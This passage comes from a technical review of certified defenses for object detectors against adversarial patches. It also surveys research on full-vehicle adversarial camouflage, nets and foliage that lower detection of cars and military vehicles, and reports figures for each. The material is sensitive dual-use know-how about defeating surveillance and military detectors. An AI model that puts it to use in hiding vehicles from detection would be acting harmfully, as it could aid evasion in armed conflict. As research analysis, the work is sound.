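DetectorGuard's low figures, by contrast, come mainly from weaknesses in the defense, such as its second network. The *DetectorGuard* paper reports tests with its smaller 32×32-pixel patch and a hypothetical conventional detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. Certified recall for patches over the object was 8.3 percent on PASCAL VOC, 2.2 percent on COCO and 2.1 percent on KITTI. Shrinking the patch to 8×8 pixels, a sixteenth of the area, raised the PASCAL VOC figure by only 2.8 points, so most of the failures would have occurred with almost any patch. ObjectSeeker avoids the second network and does much better, but it still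 can't certify an object when no part of it is visible.

### Why a certificate needs a stated size

Both defenses assume that the patch does not cover the whole vehicle. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal limit the patch so that a human can still recognise the object. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that hide the entire object from ObjectSeeker's threat model, reasoning that the problem would be meaningless if even a human could not detect the object.

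Paint can cover a whole vehicle without hiding it, unlike a printed board held in front of a truck. A person may easily recognise a tank with a pattern over its whole hull, so the tank meets the condition in *DetectorGuard* that a human can recognise it. But the proof allows the attacker to set every painted pixel to any value, and the pattern leaves no unpainted pixels on the tank.

ObjectSeeker's independence from patch size also has a limit. The running defense uses the same lines whatever the attacker does, but the certification procedure must check, for every region in R, that some mask removes the region and leaves enough of the object. This requires a list of regions, so Xiang and colleagues call certification against an unknown or unbounded attack impossible. If R had no upper limit, it would include the region that covers the entire image, and only a defense that gives the same answer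 for every image could be certified.

### The same limit for labels on every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a label, such as "road" or "truck", to each pixel. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) introduced a defense for this task called Demasked Smoothing. It hides parts of the picture, uses an image-completion network to fill them in, and runs an ordinary segmentation network on the result.

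Demasked Smoothing certifies a pixel when its label is the same in the original picture and in every filled-in version. A mask hides the patch in at least one of those versions, so nobody can change the label without raising an alert. On ADE20K, a collection of varied everyday scenes, the best network had correct, certified labels for 63 percent of pixels against a patch covering 1 percent of the image. The defense also raised false alerts on 20 percent of the pixels it labelled correctly in clean pictures.

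A stronger mode certifies the label itself, without relying on alerts. It takes a vote among at least five versions of the picture, each showing only a small share of the original columns. This mode certified 46 percent of pixels against a patch covering 0.5 percent of the picture, but it also lowered the average overlap between predicted and true areas on clean pictures from 53 to 25 percent.

These averages can be high even when no pixels on a vehicle are certified. Suppose a mask covers an entire truck in a field. The completion network has only the surroundings as input, so it will probably fill the hole with grass, and the segmentation network will label it "grass". This disagrees with the "truck" label in the original picture, so the truck's pixels are not certified. The sky and most of the field may still be certified, which can give the picture a high share of certified pixels.

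The results for different classes fit this explanation. In the alert mode, Demasked Smoothing certified an average of 57 percent of the pixels in classes that usually fill a large part of the picture, such as sky, road and buildings, compared with 33 percent across all classes. Yatsura and colleagues say that not even a human could properly segment a small object completely covered by a patch, and that certification needs an upper limit on the patch size.

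### Newer defenses

No certified detector from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced ObjectSeeker. Most recent work on certificates, such as MRCert (Zhou et al., October 2026), concerns classifiers.

The most closely related defense is *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which provides certificates for classifiers that list every kind of object in a picture. On COCO, its certified average precision, a score that combines how many of the objects it lists with how often it is right, was 41.8 percent. A more exact analysis of the patch's possible locations raised this to 44.9 percent. The defense doesn't draw boxes around objects, so it can't show an operator where a truck is. Guessing from a road that a picture contains a truck is also easier than guessing where the truck is.

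Defenses without certificates still attract much of the attention for detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defenses on 11 detectors and ranks NutNet, which has no certificate, as the most effective. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches but not at restoring the missing detections.

*DisPatch* (2025) presents another unproven defense and compares it with ObjectSeeker, which is certified. ObjectSeeker did much worse than in its original tests because most of the pictures contained several patches, and its masks can be relied on to remove only one. A column of three painted vehicles would cause the same problem even if the paint left part of each vehicle bare.

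## How full-vehicle patterns and nets affect detectors

A detector may still find a painted vehicle for which it has no certificate. Paint is weaker than the attacker in the impossibility proof, so only tests can show how well a real pattern hides a vehicle. In one recent simulation, a computed pattern made a detector miss a car from nearly every angle. Ordinary nets and branches are not designed to fool detectors, but in photographs of real military vehicles they still lowered a detector's score by about a third.

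### Testing paint on a computer

Repainting a vehicle for every trial would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly work with a 3D computer model. The pattern is a texture, a flat image that software wraps around the model's surface. A renderer places the textured vehicle in a scene, which many studies take from the driving simulator CARLA, and draws it as a camera would see it from many directions and distances. An ordinary detector processes these pictures, and software gradually changes the texture to lower the detector's score for the vehicle across all the views.

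Researchers then test the finished pattern on new views, and often on detectors not used to design it. They usually measure average precision (AP), which reflects both missed vehicles and false detections. A detection normally counts as correct if the area where its box overlaps the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

A successful attack in these tests shows that at least one pattern works, but a more effective one may exist. A detector's score against a published pattern is therefore an upper limit on its score against the most effective possible pattern. A certificate instead gives a lower limit on the score under the attacks it covers.

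### From flat patches to the whole car

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for moving beyond flat patches. A patch on one side of a car can't be seen from the other side, it is too small to work at long range, and another object can easily hide it. Some earlier patterns covered more of the car but didn't fully solve these problems. Dual Attention Suppression (DAS) painted only the roof, bonnet and doors. CAMOU covered the whole car by repeating one square pattern, but Wang and colleagues still considered this essentially a patch.

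The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) instead treats the car's whole surface, except the glass, tyres and lights, as one texture. Wang and colleagues designed the pattern against the detector YOLOv3 and tested it on four others with 3,000 simulated pictures. The detectors correctly found the unpainted car in 82 to 92 percent of the pictures and the painted one in 29 to 34 percent.

They also printed the pattern, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs from eight directions. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, found the plain toy in 88.9 percent of the photographs and the camouflaged one in 24.3 percent. YOLOv5 found the camouflaged toy in 65.3 percent, about twice its detection rate in the simulation.

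Wang and colleagues also tested the painted car with part of it hidden behind another object. At the two shortest distances, the pattern still worked in at least 92 percent of the views in which YOLOv5 had found the unpainted car. Farther away, hiding up to 30 percent of the body reduced its success rate to about 62 percent, compared with 69 to 99 percent when the whole car was in view. The pattern is therefore less effective when partly covered, although they describe it as robust to partial occlusion.

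### Newer patterns and the angle of view

Later methods have produced much stronger patterns. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a single pattern designed to work on many different vehicles. RAUCA (2024) takes more account of weather and lighting. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a change that hides the car from one angle can expose it from another.

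Liang and colleagues compared these patterns on the same simulated Audi, viewed from all around at eight camera elevations. The table gives AP in percent for YOLOv3, the detector they designed their own pattern against. At 0 degrees the camera is level with the car.

| Pattern | 0° | 10° | 30° | 60° | Average of all eight elevations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 97.6 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 45.3 | 90.2 |
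| FCA | 93.4 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 3.3 | 52.6 |
| ACTIVE | 65.2 | 36.5 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 32.2 |
| RAUCA | 38.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | 12.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

FCA lowered the detector's score by only 4 points from ground level. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which are a strong sign of a car and which none of the patterns covers. From higher up, the camera sees little except painted surface. These patterns are therefore a bigger problem for a camera on a drone than for one on the ground. But the 60-degree column exaggerates the effect of paint, because YOLOv3 did poorly on the unpainted car too.

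The pattern covers slightly less than 100 percent of the vehicle because it leaves the tyres, glass and lights exposed. This doesn't help a certified defense much, because its proof would have to rely on those parts alone, whereas an ordinary detector can combine them with the shape of the painted body.

The newest pattern also kept YOLOv3's AP below 6 percent at noon, at sunset, at night, in fog and in rain, and below 4 percent at every distance from 5 to 15 m. It was weaker against five detectors that Liang and colleagues had not used to design it. Those detectors' AP was between 6.3 and 28.3 percent, compared with at least 90 percent on the unpainted car. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the other side uses should expect a smaller, though still large, drop in AP.

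These distances are very short for a military camera. Liang and colleagues found that moving the camera away didn't consistently help the attack, because the fine detail of the pattern fades as the car gets smaller in the image. Their results can't be extended to a vehicle 1,000 m away, like the one in the earlier example.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Faster R-CNN detected the FCA car in 34 percent of pictures in the original simulation, but its AP was 68 percent when Liang and colleagues retested the pattern with different views and a slightly different measure. Comparisons within one paper, such as those in the table above, are more reliable.

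### Repainting vehicles in photographs

A simulator offers only a limited set of vehicles and scenes. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used real photographs instead. They trained an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph so that it keeps its shape, matches the scene's colours and lowers a detector's confidence. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings. The other copies something typical of that kind of scene, such as grass in the countryside, so that the vehicle wouldn't need repainting every time it moved.

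The tests used COCO and LINZ, a collection of aerial photographs of New Zealand. On LINZ, the AP of Faster R-CNN and a newer detector, ViTDet, fell from about 98 percent on the original pictures to between 11 and 28 percent on the edited ones. On COCO, it fell from 85.6 and 91.4 percent to between 12 and 20 percent.

A good part of this loss came from blending in. An earlier stage of Fang and colleagues' generator, which matched the vehicle to its surroundings without using any detector, lowered AP by 18 to 21 points on COCO and by 6 to 45 points on LINZ. A crew could therefore make a detector less reliable without knowing anything about it, but optimising against the detector made the loss far larger.

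The edited vehicles also fooled models not used in the training. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 scored at least 88 percent on the original pictures and between 19 and 40 percent on the edited ones. Fang and colleagues asked multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, whether a vehicle was present. Their accuracy on LINZ fell from 96.3 percent to about 11 percent. Filtering noise from the pictures, a simple defense without a proof, raised the detectors' AP on COCO to only 27 to 37 percent.

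These results probably overstate what paint could do. The generator makes a new design for each photograph and only for that viewpoint, while a painted vehicle has to keep the same pattern from every side. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's 3D shape or its materials. When they pasted some of the repainted vehicles into new backgrounds of the same kind, Faster R-CNN's AP was 38.2 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the unpainted vehicles. This suggests that the pattern's effect doesn't depend on one exact location, but each vehicle was still shown from the same angle.

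### Toy cars and projected paint

None of these studies tested an optimised pattern on a full-size vehicle. Their physical tests used small models, usually with a printed pattern glued on, like the toy car in the FCA study. Liang and colleagues used 1:24 models and found them harder to hide than the simulated car, especially from low angles.

Several other groups have run similar tests. *CNCA* (2024) used 1:12 models of an Audi. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) also used 1:12 Audi models, and compared six patterns and an unpainted car in 4,032 photographs taken in sunlight, shadow and darkness. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) used a 1:20 model of a Chevrolet on a rotating platform.

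*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) tested patterns on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi, using 100 photographs of each. The new pattern lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 52.9 percent, and the four older ones, including FCA and RAUCA, had less effect on that detector. In the simulation by Liang and colleagues, RAUCA had reduced Faster R-CNN's AP to 23 percent. The two tests differ in too many ways to measure exactly how much effect a pattern loses when printed, but the loss could be large.

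Fang and colleagues projected the edited pictures onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed the result. By their measure, all 15 test pictures fooled Faster R-CNN. However, they counted a vehicle as found only if the detector's confidence was above 0.948 for the aerial scenes or 0.806 for the COCO scenes. Some of the camouflaged vehicles scored as high as about 0.5 or 0.7, so an operator who set a lower threshold might have detected them, but with more false alarms.

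A model car also leaves out much of what happens to a real vehicle. Mud covers parts of the pattern, paint fades, and sunlight reflects differently off a large curved panel than off printed paper. But a full-size vehicle has room for finer detail than a model. Without a full-size test, it's hard to know which of these differences matters most.

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that unrestricted textures were highly effective in aerial images, while textures that would be easier to put on a real vehicle were less effective. Changing only the vehicle's shape was also less effective than using an unrestricted texture. Combining a practical texture with a change of shape was nearly as effective as an unrestricted texture.

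### How much depends on the area covered

Patch certificates apply only to patches of limited area, so it matters whether these patterns work because they are large. The simplest test is to extend one method's pattern over more of the same vehicle. Wang and colleagues did this with DAS, which originally covered only the roof, bonnet and doors. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each detector found the car.

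| Detector | Simulation: partial | Simulation: full | Toy car: partial | Toy car: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 72.6 | 60.5 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.1 | 51.4 | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| SSD | 68.8 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 43.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 70.2 | 52.1 | 68.1 | 45.8 |

Full coverage helped the attacker every time, by 11 to 19 points in the simulation and by 6 to 22 points on the toy car. But the FCA pattern, which covers about the same area as the full version of DAS, lowered the simulated scores by a further 17 to 28 points. The pattern's design can therefore matter at least as much as how much of the car it covers.

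Fang and colleagues found a much larger gap between patches and whole-vehicle patterns. Two methods that put a patch on the vehicle lowered AP by 2 to 12 points, while repainting the whole vehicle lowered it by 70 to 85 points on average. The comparison favours whole-vehicle patterns, because each patch method used the same patch in every photograph, while the generator made a new whole-vehicle design for each one. Faint noise spread over the vehicle lowered AP by at most 15 points, so covering a large area isn't enough if the change is weak.

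A LINZ picture is 112 pixels wide and each pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground, so a repainted car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide takes up about 4 percent of the picture. That is only slightly more than the largest patch size commonly used in certification papers.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives further evidence on area from a study of people. Its patterns resemble the splinter camouflage on some uniforms. A computer scatters 256 points over a square and gives each one a colour from a fixed palette. Every pixel takes essentially the colour of the nearest point. The computer then optimises the pattern to fool a detector by moving only the points. The researchers tried five palettes and compared each optimised pattern with random ones in the same colours.

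In the first test, the patterns appeared as patches on people in COCO photographs. AP was about 0.45 with random patterns, and optimising them lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.06. In the second test, the patterns covered all the clothing of computer-generated people. Optimising them lowered AP by 0.32 to 0.43, from between 0.59 and 0.70 to between 0.26 and 0.29.

Area may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments also used different pictures and different training. Another of the study's experiments compared two kinds of pattern on clothing, in the same setting and covering the same area. Patterns trained as patches lowered AP by only 0.06 to 0.08, while patterns trained as clothing lowered it by 0.35 to 0.51. Most of that difference must come from the training. The researchers suggest that the patch patterns did worse because they were trained on far fewer pictures.

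Area still seems to matter, because the patterns trained as clothing lowered AP by only 0.04 to 0.07 when the researchers used them as patches. In this study, a strong effect required both a large surface and a pattern trained for it. That fits the results for cars, but the study includes no vehicles and no physical test. Clothes also bend and fold, unlike a hull.

The colours were also essential. With the same shapes but a different palette, the patterns worked no better than random ones. Changing a single colour weakened them less, raising the detector's AP by up to about 0.17. Fading, dust or a poor colour match could weaken such a pattern on a real surface. The fixed palette also makes this attacker much weaker than the one in the patch threat model.

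### Foliage, nets and real military vehicles

Armies usually hide vehicles with branches and nets, which are not optimised against any particular detector. Unlike paint, these materials break up the vehicle's outline and physically cover parts of it, which can include the wheels or tracks that an optimised paint pattern leaves in view.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured the effect of full-vehicle patterns and nets on detection in photographs of real military vehicles. Most of the group works at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They trained the GroundingDINO detector to find and identify 15 types of vehicle, using 24 pictures of each type without camouflage (360 in total).

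Stein and colleagues could find camouflaged pictures of only seven vehicle types: the CV90, PzH 2000, M1A2, T-90, Leopard 2, M109 and Fennek. The test set has 303 of these pictures, showing vehicles under foliage, nets or multi-spectral covers. Armies use these covers against thermal cameras and other sensors as well as ordinary cameras. Stein and colleagues compared these pictures with 190 of the same seven types without camouflage.

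The table gives mean average precision in percent, averaged over the vehicle types and over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box fits the vehicle. The last two columns give the results when a quarter of the training pictures were altered copies, with either black bars across them or camouflage added by an image-editing model.

| Test pictures | Number | Ordinary training | With black bars | With added camouflage |
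|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Nets | 141 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 69 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

With ordinary training, foliage lowered the score by 32.5 points, nets by 26.2 and multi-spectral covers by 11.2. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape, since foliage and nets disrupt the vehicle's edges and outline, while multi-spectral covers mostly change its surface and leave the barrel and hull recognisable. However, the pictures of multi-spectral covers include only four of the seven vehicle types. One of them is the Fennek, a wheeled scout car that looks quite unlike a tank, so these pictures may simply have been easier.

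The score depends on both finding a vehicle and naming its type correctly. Stein and colleagues argue that naming was harder, because most of the photographs are ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle is still plainly visible. Six of the seven types also share a barrel, turret, hull and tracks, and camouflage hides the details that distinguish them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately. For a camera a kilometre away, finding the vehicle might be the main difficulty.

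Stein and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training the detector on edited pictures, without using any real camouflaged vehicles. The best general result came from Qwen Image Edit, an openly available model that added foliage, nets and covers to the training pictures from written instructions. Training on these pictures raised the overall score from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 44 percent of the loss caused by camouflage. The detector also did about as well as before on vehicles without camouflage.

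The black bars are similar to the masks used to train classifiers for PatchCleanser. They covered 20 to 40 percent of each altered picture, and training with them recovered 5.8 of the 29.8 lost points. Training on partly hidden vehicles therefore helps against real camouflage too, but realistic examples helped more than twice as much. For foliage, training with added camouflage gained 20.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the bars.

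The same method failed on multi-spectral covers, where it scored lower than ordinary training. Stein and colleagues think the editing model had rarely seen such covers and drew them badly. They fine-tuned it on 14 pairs of pictures, each showing a vehicle with and without a cover, and used its output for half of the training pictures. This raised the score for multi-spectral covers to 79.8, but the score for all camouflage together fell from 69.9 to 64.9.

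These figures come from one detector and a fairly small set of web images. They also apply to camouflage that stays the same while the defender retrains the detector. An opponent with an optimised pattern could compute a new one against the retrained detector, but Stein and colleagues did not test this.

### What armies have put on their vehicles

There appears to be no reliable public evidence that any army has fielded a pattern optimised against a detector. An army that had might well keep it secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none is in use. Military organisations are interested in the research. Most of the FCA researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and the US Army's research laboratory funded and took part in the work by Fang and colleagues.

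The closest known case comes from Ukraine. In *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple wrote that Russian forces were painting vehicles with vivid stripes, similar to the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the stripes may work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the pictures a classifier learned from. This effect doesn't require optimised stripes, but nobody has published measurements of how often the drones miss a striped truck.

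Other recent patterns have different purposes. In December, *US Air Force debuts ‘Reaper’ camo to mimic enemy forces* (Fletcher, 2026) described the US Air Force's "Reaper" scheme, which is for training fighter pilots. Outside the military, the security researcher Bill Swearingen makes car wraps and clothing that can hinder some surveillance algorithms, according to *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026).

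Humphreys expects any particular paint job to work only briefly. One likely reason is that the other side can photograph the striped trucks and add the photographs to its training data. Results from Stein and colleagues suggest the other side might not need many photographs, since it could use an image-editing model to put the same stripes on pictures it already has.

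## Guarantees that limit what the pattern looks like instead of its size

Retraining a detector on striped trucks helps it detect stripes but doesn't guarantee that it will detect other patterns. The patch model can't provide that guarantee for a fully painted truck, because it allows the attacker to cover the truck with an exact picture of the grass behind it. A proof therefore has to assume that some patterns are impossible. Researchers have built several of the parts such a proof would need, mostly for other purposes.

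### The attacked image as a rendering

Let M be the vehicle's shape and τ (tau) the texture on its surface. Let θ (theta) stand for everything else that affects the picture, such as the camera's position, the light and the background. A renderer R turns these into an image:

x' = R(M, τ, θ)

*Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) uses this notation to compute textures that mislead the vision software in video-game cheating programs. An attacker of that kind looks for a texture that works well on average over many values of θ. A certificate has to cover the worst case instead. For a defense D and the correct answer y, it requires

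D(R(M, τ, θ)) = y for every τ in T and every θ in Θ,

where T is the set of textures the attacker can produce and Θ is the set of views and lighting conditions that the proof covers. T is the content limit. It says nothing about area, so the texture may cover the whole vehicle.

In the patch model, an attacker who controls a region of 180×61 pixels chooses 32,940 colour values independently. In the rendering model, the attacker chooses a texture and the renderer computes the pixels from it. The outline, the tyres and the shadow under the hull do not change, and a panel facing away from the sun looks darker whatever its colour.

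The attacker also has to use the same texture in every picture, but this gives the defender limited help. Suppose the texture matches the grass perfectly from one camera position and stands out from every other. A defense that processes one picture at a time still fails at that one position, so it has no certificate there. Only a defense that combines several views can exploit the mismatch.

T therefore has to exclude any texture that hides the vehicle from even one view in Θ. Restricting the palette may not be enough, because armies choose greens and browns that match the background, and an attacker who can mix those colours pixel by pixel could still paint a convincing patch of grass. A useful limit would probably also have to restrict how fine the pattern is. Real paint may satisfy this limit, but somebody would have to measure how fine a pattern a crew can paint on a hull.

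The tests on cars showed that an attack can work well even if the pattern has to wrap around an object. *Tex3D* (2026) found the same with AI models that control robots. The failure rate caused by flat patches fell from 100 percent to 67.4 percent when the camera angle changed and to 63.4 percent when the object rotated. Textures computed for the object's whole surface lost less of their effect.

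### Certificates for small changes to every pixel

The simplest limit on content is to keep the new paint close to the old colours. Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier's label against small changes anywhere in a picture, and it works with large networks. It adds different random noise to each of thousands of copies of the picture and returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

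Suppose the noise in every colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier gives the most common label with probability p_a and the next most common with probability p_b. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer can't change if the altered picture is within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

from the original. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If the classifier gives one label to 99 percent of the noisy copies and another to the remaining 1 percent, the radius is 2.33σ. The proof works because a change much smaller than the noise leaves the noisy copies of the two pictures looking almost alike, so the vote can't shift very far.

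The distance is Euclidean. To calculate it, one squares the change in every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Take the enlarged crop from the earlier example, in which the vehicle measures 180×61 pixels. If new paint changes every colour channel by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is

√(180 × 61 × 3 × 0.3²) ≈ 54.

Published certificates for ImageNet have far smaller radii. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by cleaning up noise. They then train the classifier on the cases where this cleaning fails worst. They certified 64 percent of 100 ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1.0, 40 percent at 2.0 and 29 percent at 3.0, the largest radius in their comparison. The earlier version of the method certified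 22 percent at 3.0.

The table shows what a radius of 3.0 would mean for a repainted vehicle. The middle row assumes a crop at the camera's original resolution, with the vehicle 1,000 m away.

| Vehicle in the input (pixels) | Distance for a change of 0.3 per channel | Largest uniform change within a radius of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 9×3 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 77×26 | 23 | 0.039 |
| 180×61 | 54 | 0.017 |

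In the last row, the certificate covers a change of about 4 levels out of 255 in each channel, which a person would hardly notice, so it does not cover replacing green paint with brown.

More noise can't close the gap. The defense has to estimate p_a from a limited number of copies, and Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000. Even if all of them get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident only that p_a is at least 0.9993. That limits the radius to about 3.2σ, so a radius of 54 needs a σ of about 17. Colour values run only from 0 to 1, and no classifier could find a truck under that much noise. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit only to about 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to that many per ImageNet picture and needed over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 pictures.

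Even moderate noise reduces the share of pictures that can be certified at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that a standard model with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4 percent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 but none at 2.0. With σ = 1.0, it certified 47.8 percent at 0.5 and 24.0 percent at 2.0. The paper's own method, which chooses the noise level for each picture and certifies that choice as well, reached 60.6 percent at 0.5 and 17.0 percent at 2.0. This improves the balance between small and large radii, but these radii are still far below 54.

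In the first row of the table, a repaint of a 9×3-pixel vehicle fits inside the radius. But if the grass behind the vehicle also differs from it by 0.3 in every channel, the picture of the empty field is within the same radius, so the identical-image argument applies again. Whatever the vehicle's size, a certificate that covers a large enough repaint also covers erasing a vehicle whose colours differ from the background by no more than the repaint changes them.

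The distance measures only the length of a change, not whether it forms a coat of paint or scattered dots. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, make the same objection about physical changes in general. A set large enough to include these changes also includes many pictures that no physical change could produce, which makes the bounds too loose to prove anything.

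### Pushing colour ranges through a network

Interval bound propagation, the method behind the original certified patch defense by Chiang and colleagues, lets the defender set a separate range for every pixel. Each colour value may be anything from 0 to 1 inside the patch, while the range outside it contains only the value in the clean picture.

The method then calculates what range each unit in the network can reach. It represents a range by its centre and its half-width, the distance from the centre to either end. For a layer with weights W and constants b,

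new centre = W × centre + b

new half-width = |W| × half-width,

where |W| means that every weight is made positive. If the layer ends with a function that never decreases, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, the method applies it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the picture has a certificate if the lowest possible score for the right label is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other label. Chiang and colleagues repeat this for every position of the patch.

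A palette would narrow the starting ranges. The patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* give every pixel the colour

f(p) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + wₙcₙ,

where the c's come from a fixed palette and the weights are positive and add up to 1. No pixel can therefore be redder than the reddest colour in the palette or less red than the least red one, and the same goes for green and blue.

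Suppose a crew has a green paint with red, green and blue values of (0.25, 0.32, 0.18), a brown of (0.35, 0.26, 0.18) and a black of (0.10, 0.10, 0.10). Across the three paints, red ranges from 0.10 to 0.35, green from 0.10 to 0.32 and blue from 0.10 to 0.18. These ranges average less than a fifth of the full range from 0 to 1.

To see how much this might help, take a unit that averages all the colour values in the picture. A 5×5 patch whose pixels can be any colour, on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture, can move the average by 0.012 in either direction from the middle of its range. A 180×61 vehicle with the same freedom, in a 224×224 picture, can move it by 0.109. Limiting the vehicle to the three paints cuts this by more than four fifths, to 0.020, which is still more than the 5×5 patch can manage on CIFAR-10.

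Even that small patch was hard to certify. Chiang and colleagues certified an average of 41.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images against a 2×2 patch and 24.9 percent against a 5×5 patch across three networks. The networks needed special training to keep the ranges narrow, which lowered clean accuracy from 66.5 to 33.9 percent in the 5×5 case. They thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

The main problem is that interval arithmetic does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose one unit subtracts the red value of a pixel from that of its neighbour, and both pixels show the same paint, so the true difference is zero. Interval arithmetic allows one pixel to be 0.10 while the other is 0.35, so it gives a range from −0.25 to 0.25. If another unit subtracts them in the opposite order and the next layer adds the two results, the sum is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.5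 to 0.5. A large painted region creates many such errors, and they can compound through the many layers of a deep network.

The starting ranges also contain colours that the crew can't mix. The ranges for the three paints above include red of 0.35 with green of 0.10, a dark red that no combination of the paints produces. Changes in sunlight widen the ranges even when the paint stays the same. If the proof has to cover light half as bright, the bottom of each range falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

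More careful methods keep track of some of these relationships. CROWN, a widely used one, bounds each unit's value with linear formulas instead of two fixed numbers. If both pixels depend on the same paint colour, CROWN can cancel that shared dependence when it subtracts one pixel from the other. Still, Sun and colleagues say that methods giving exact guarantees, rather than ones that hold with high probability, scale poorly to large models.

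Chiang and colleagues demonstrated interval certificates for a small patch whose pixels can take any value. In theory, the same method could cover a whole vehicle by limiting pixels to the narrower ranges of a palette, and the proof would need no new theory. But it is doubtful that this would certify any pictures with a detector good enough to use.

### Colour ranges in a rendered scene

A proof about texture also has to connect the colours on the vehicle to the pixels in the picture. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) appears to come closest to doing this. Its software, AbstractSplat, calculates a range for each pixel that provably contains the pixel's colour in every rendering from a given set of scenes and camera positions.

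The scenes consist of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that together form a 3D model. Software can fit such a model to ordinary photographs. The renderer colours each pixel by adding up the colours of the splats along the line of sight, giving less weight to those that are transparent or hidden behind others.

In one test, Li and colleagues kept the camera still and let the red values of the splats in two trees change by any amount from 0 to 0.5. The calculated ranges contained every pixel colour they found by sampling. These ranges are proven limits on the appearance of whole objects, however much of the picture the objects fill. But Li and colleagues didn't run a classifier or detector on the ranges. They also changed only the red channel, and the test didn't involve camouflage.

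Colour is the easy part of this calculation. If the camera and the shapes stay fixed, so do the weights, and a pixel's colour is

weight₁ × colour₁ + weight₂ × colour₂ + ...

Because all the weights are zero or positive, a pixel is brightest when every splat is set to its brightest colour and darkest when every splat is set to its darkest. If a pixel at the edge of a truck gets 60 percent of its colour from paint and 40 percent from grass, a paint range of 0.25 gives a pixel range of 0.15. Each pixel's range is exact, but the ranges don't show how the colours of different pixels depend on one another.

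Moving the camera is much harder, because the weights change and different splats may come to the front. For a 10 cm camera shift in a scene with a Lego bulldozer, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.85, where a gap of 1.73 means the pixel could be any colour. Sampling camera positions at random gave an average gap of 0.31. The calculation took 45 minutes for an 80×80-pixel picture, even after Li and colleagues divided the shift into 20 smaller ranges. At least one pixel's range covered every possible colour.

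One possible vehicle certificate would combine these parts. The defender would model the vehicle as splats, let their colours vary within a palette, and use CROWN or a similar method to carry the resulting pixel ranges through a classifier. Li and colleagues describe their work as coming before network verification, so the two fit together, but wide pixel ranges would make verification very difficult.

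Another limitation is that the proof would apply directly only to the splat model, not to the vehicle. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls it an open question whether such learned scene models represent real scenes soundly. If the model has the wrong reflections on a windscreen, a valid proof about the model could still be wrong about a photograph of the real vehicle.

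### Certificates over camera movement, colour shifts and descriptions

Durand and colleagues go further on the network side, but they vary the camera instead of the texture. Their method covers flat objects such as road signs and runway markings. It traces each pixel in the new view back to a point in the original picture, and from this derives how the pixel's value depends on the camera's angle.

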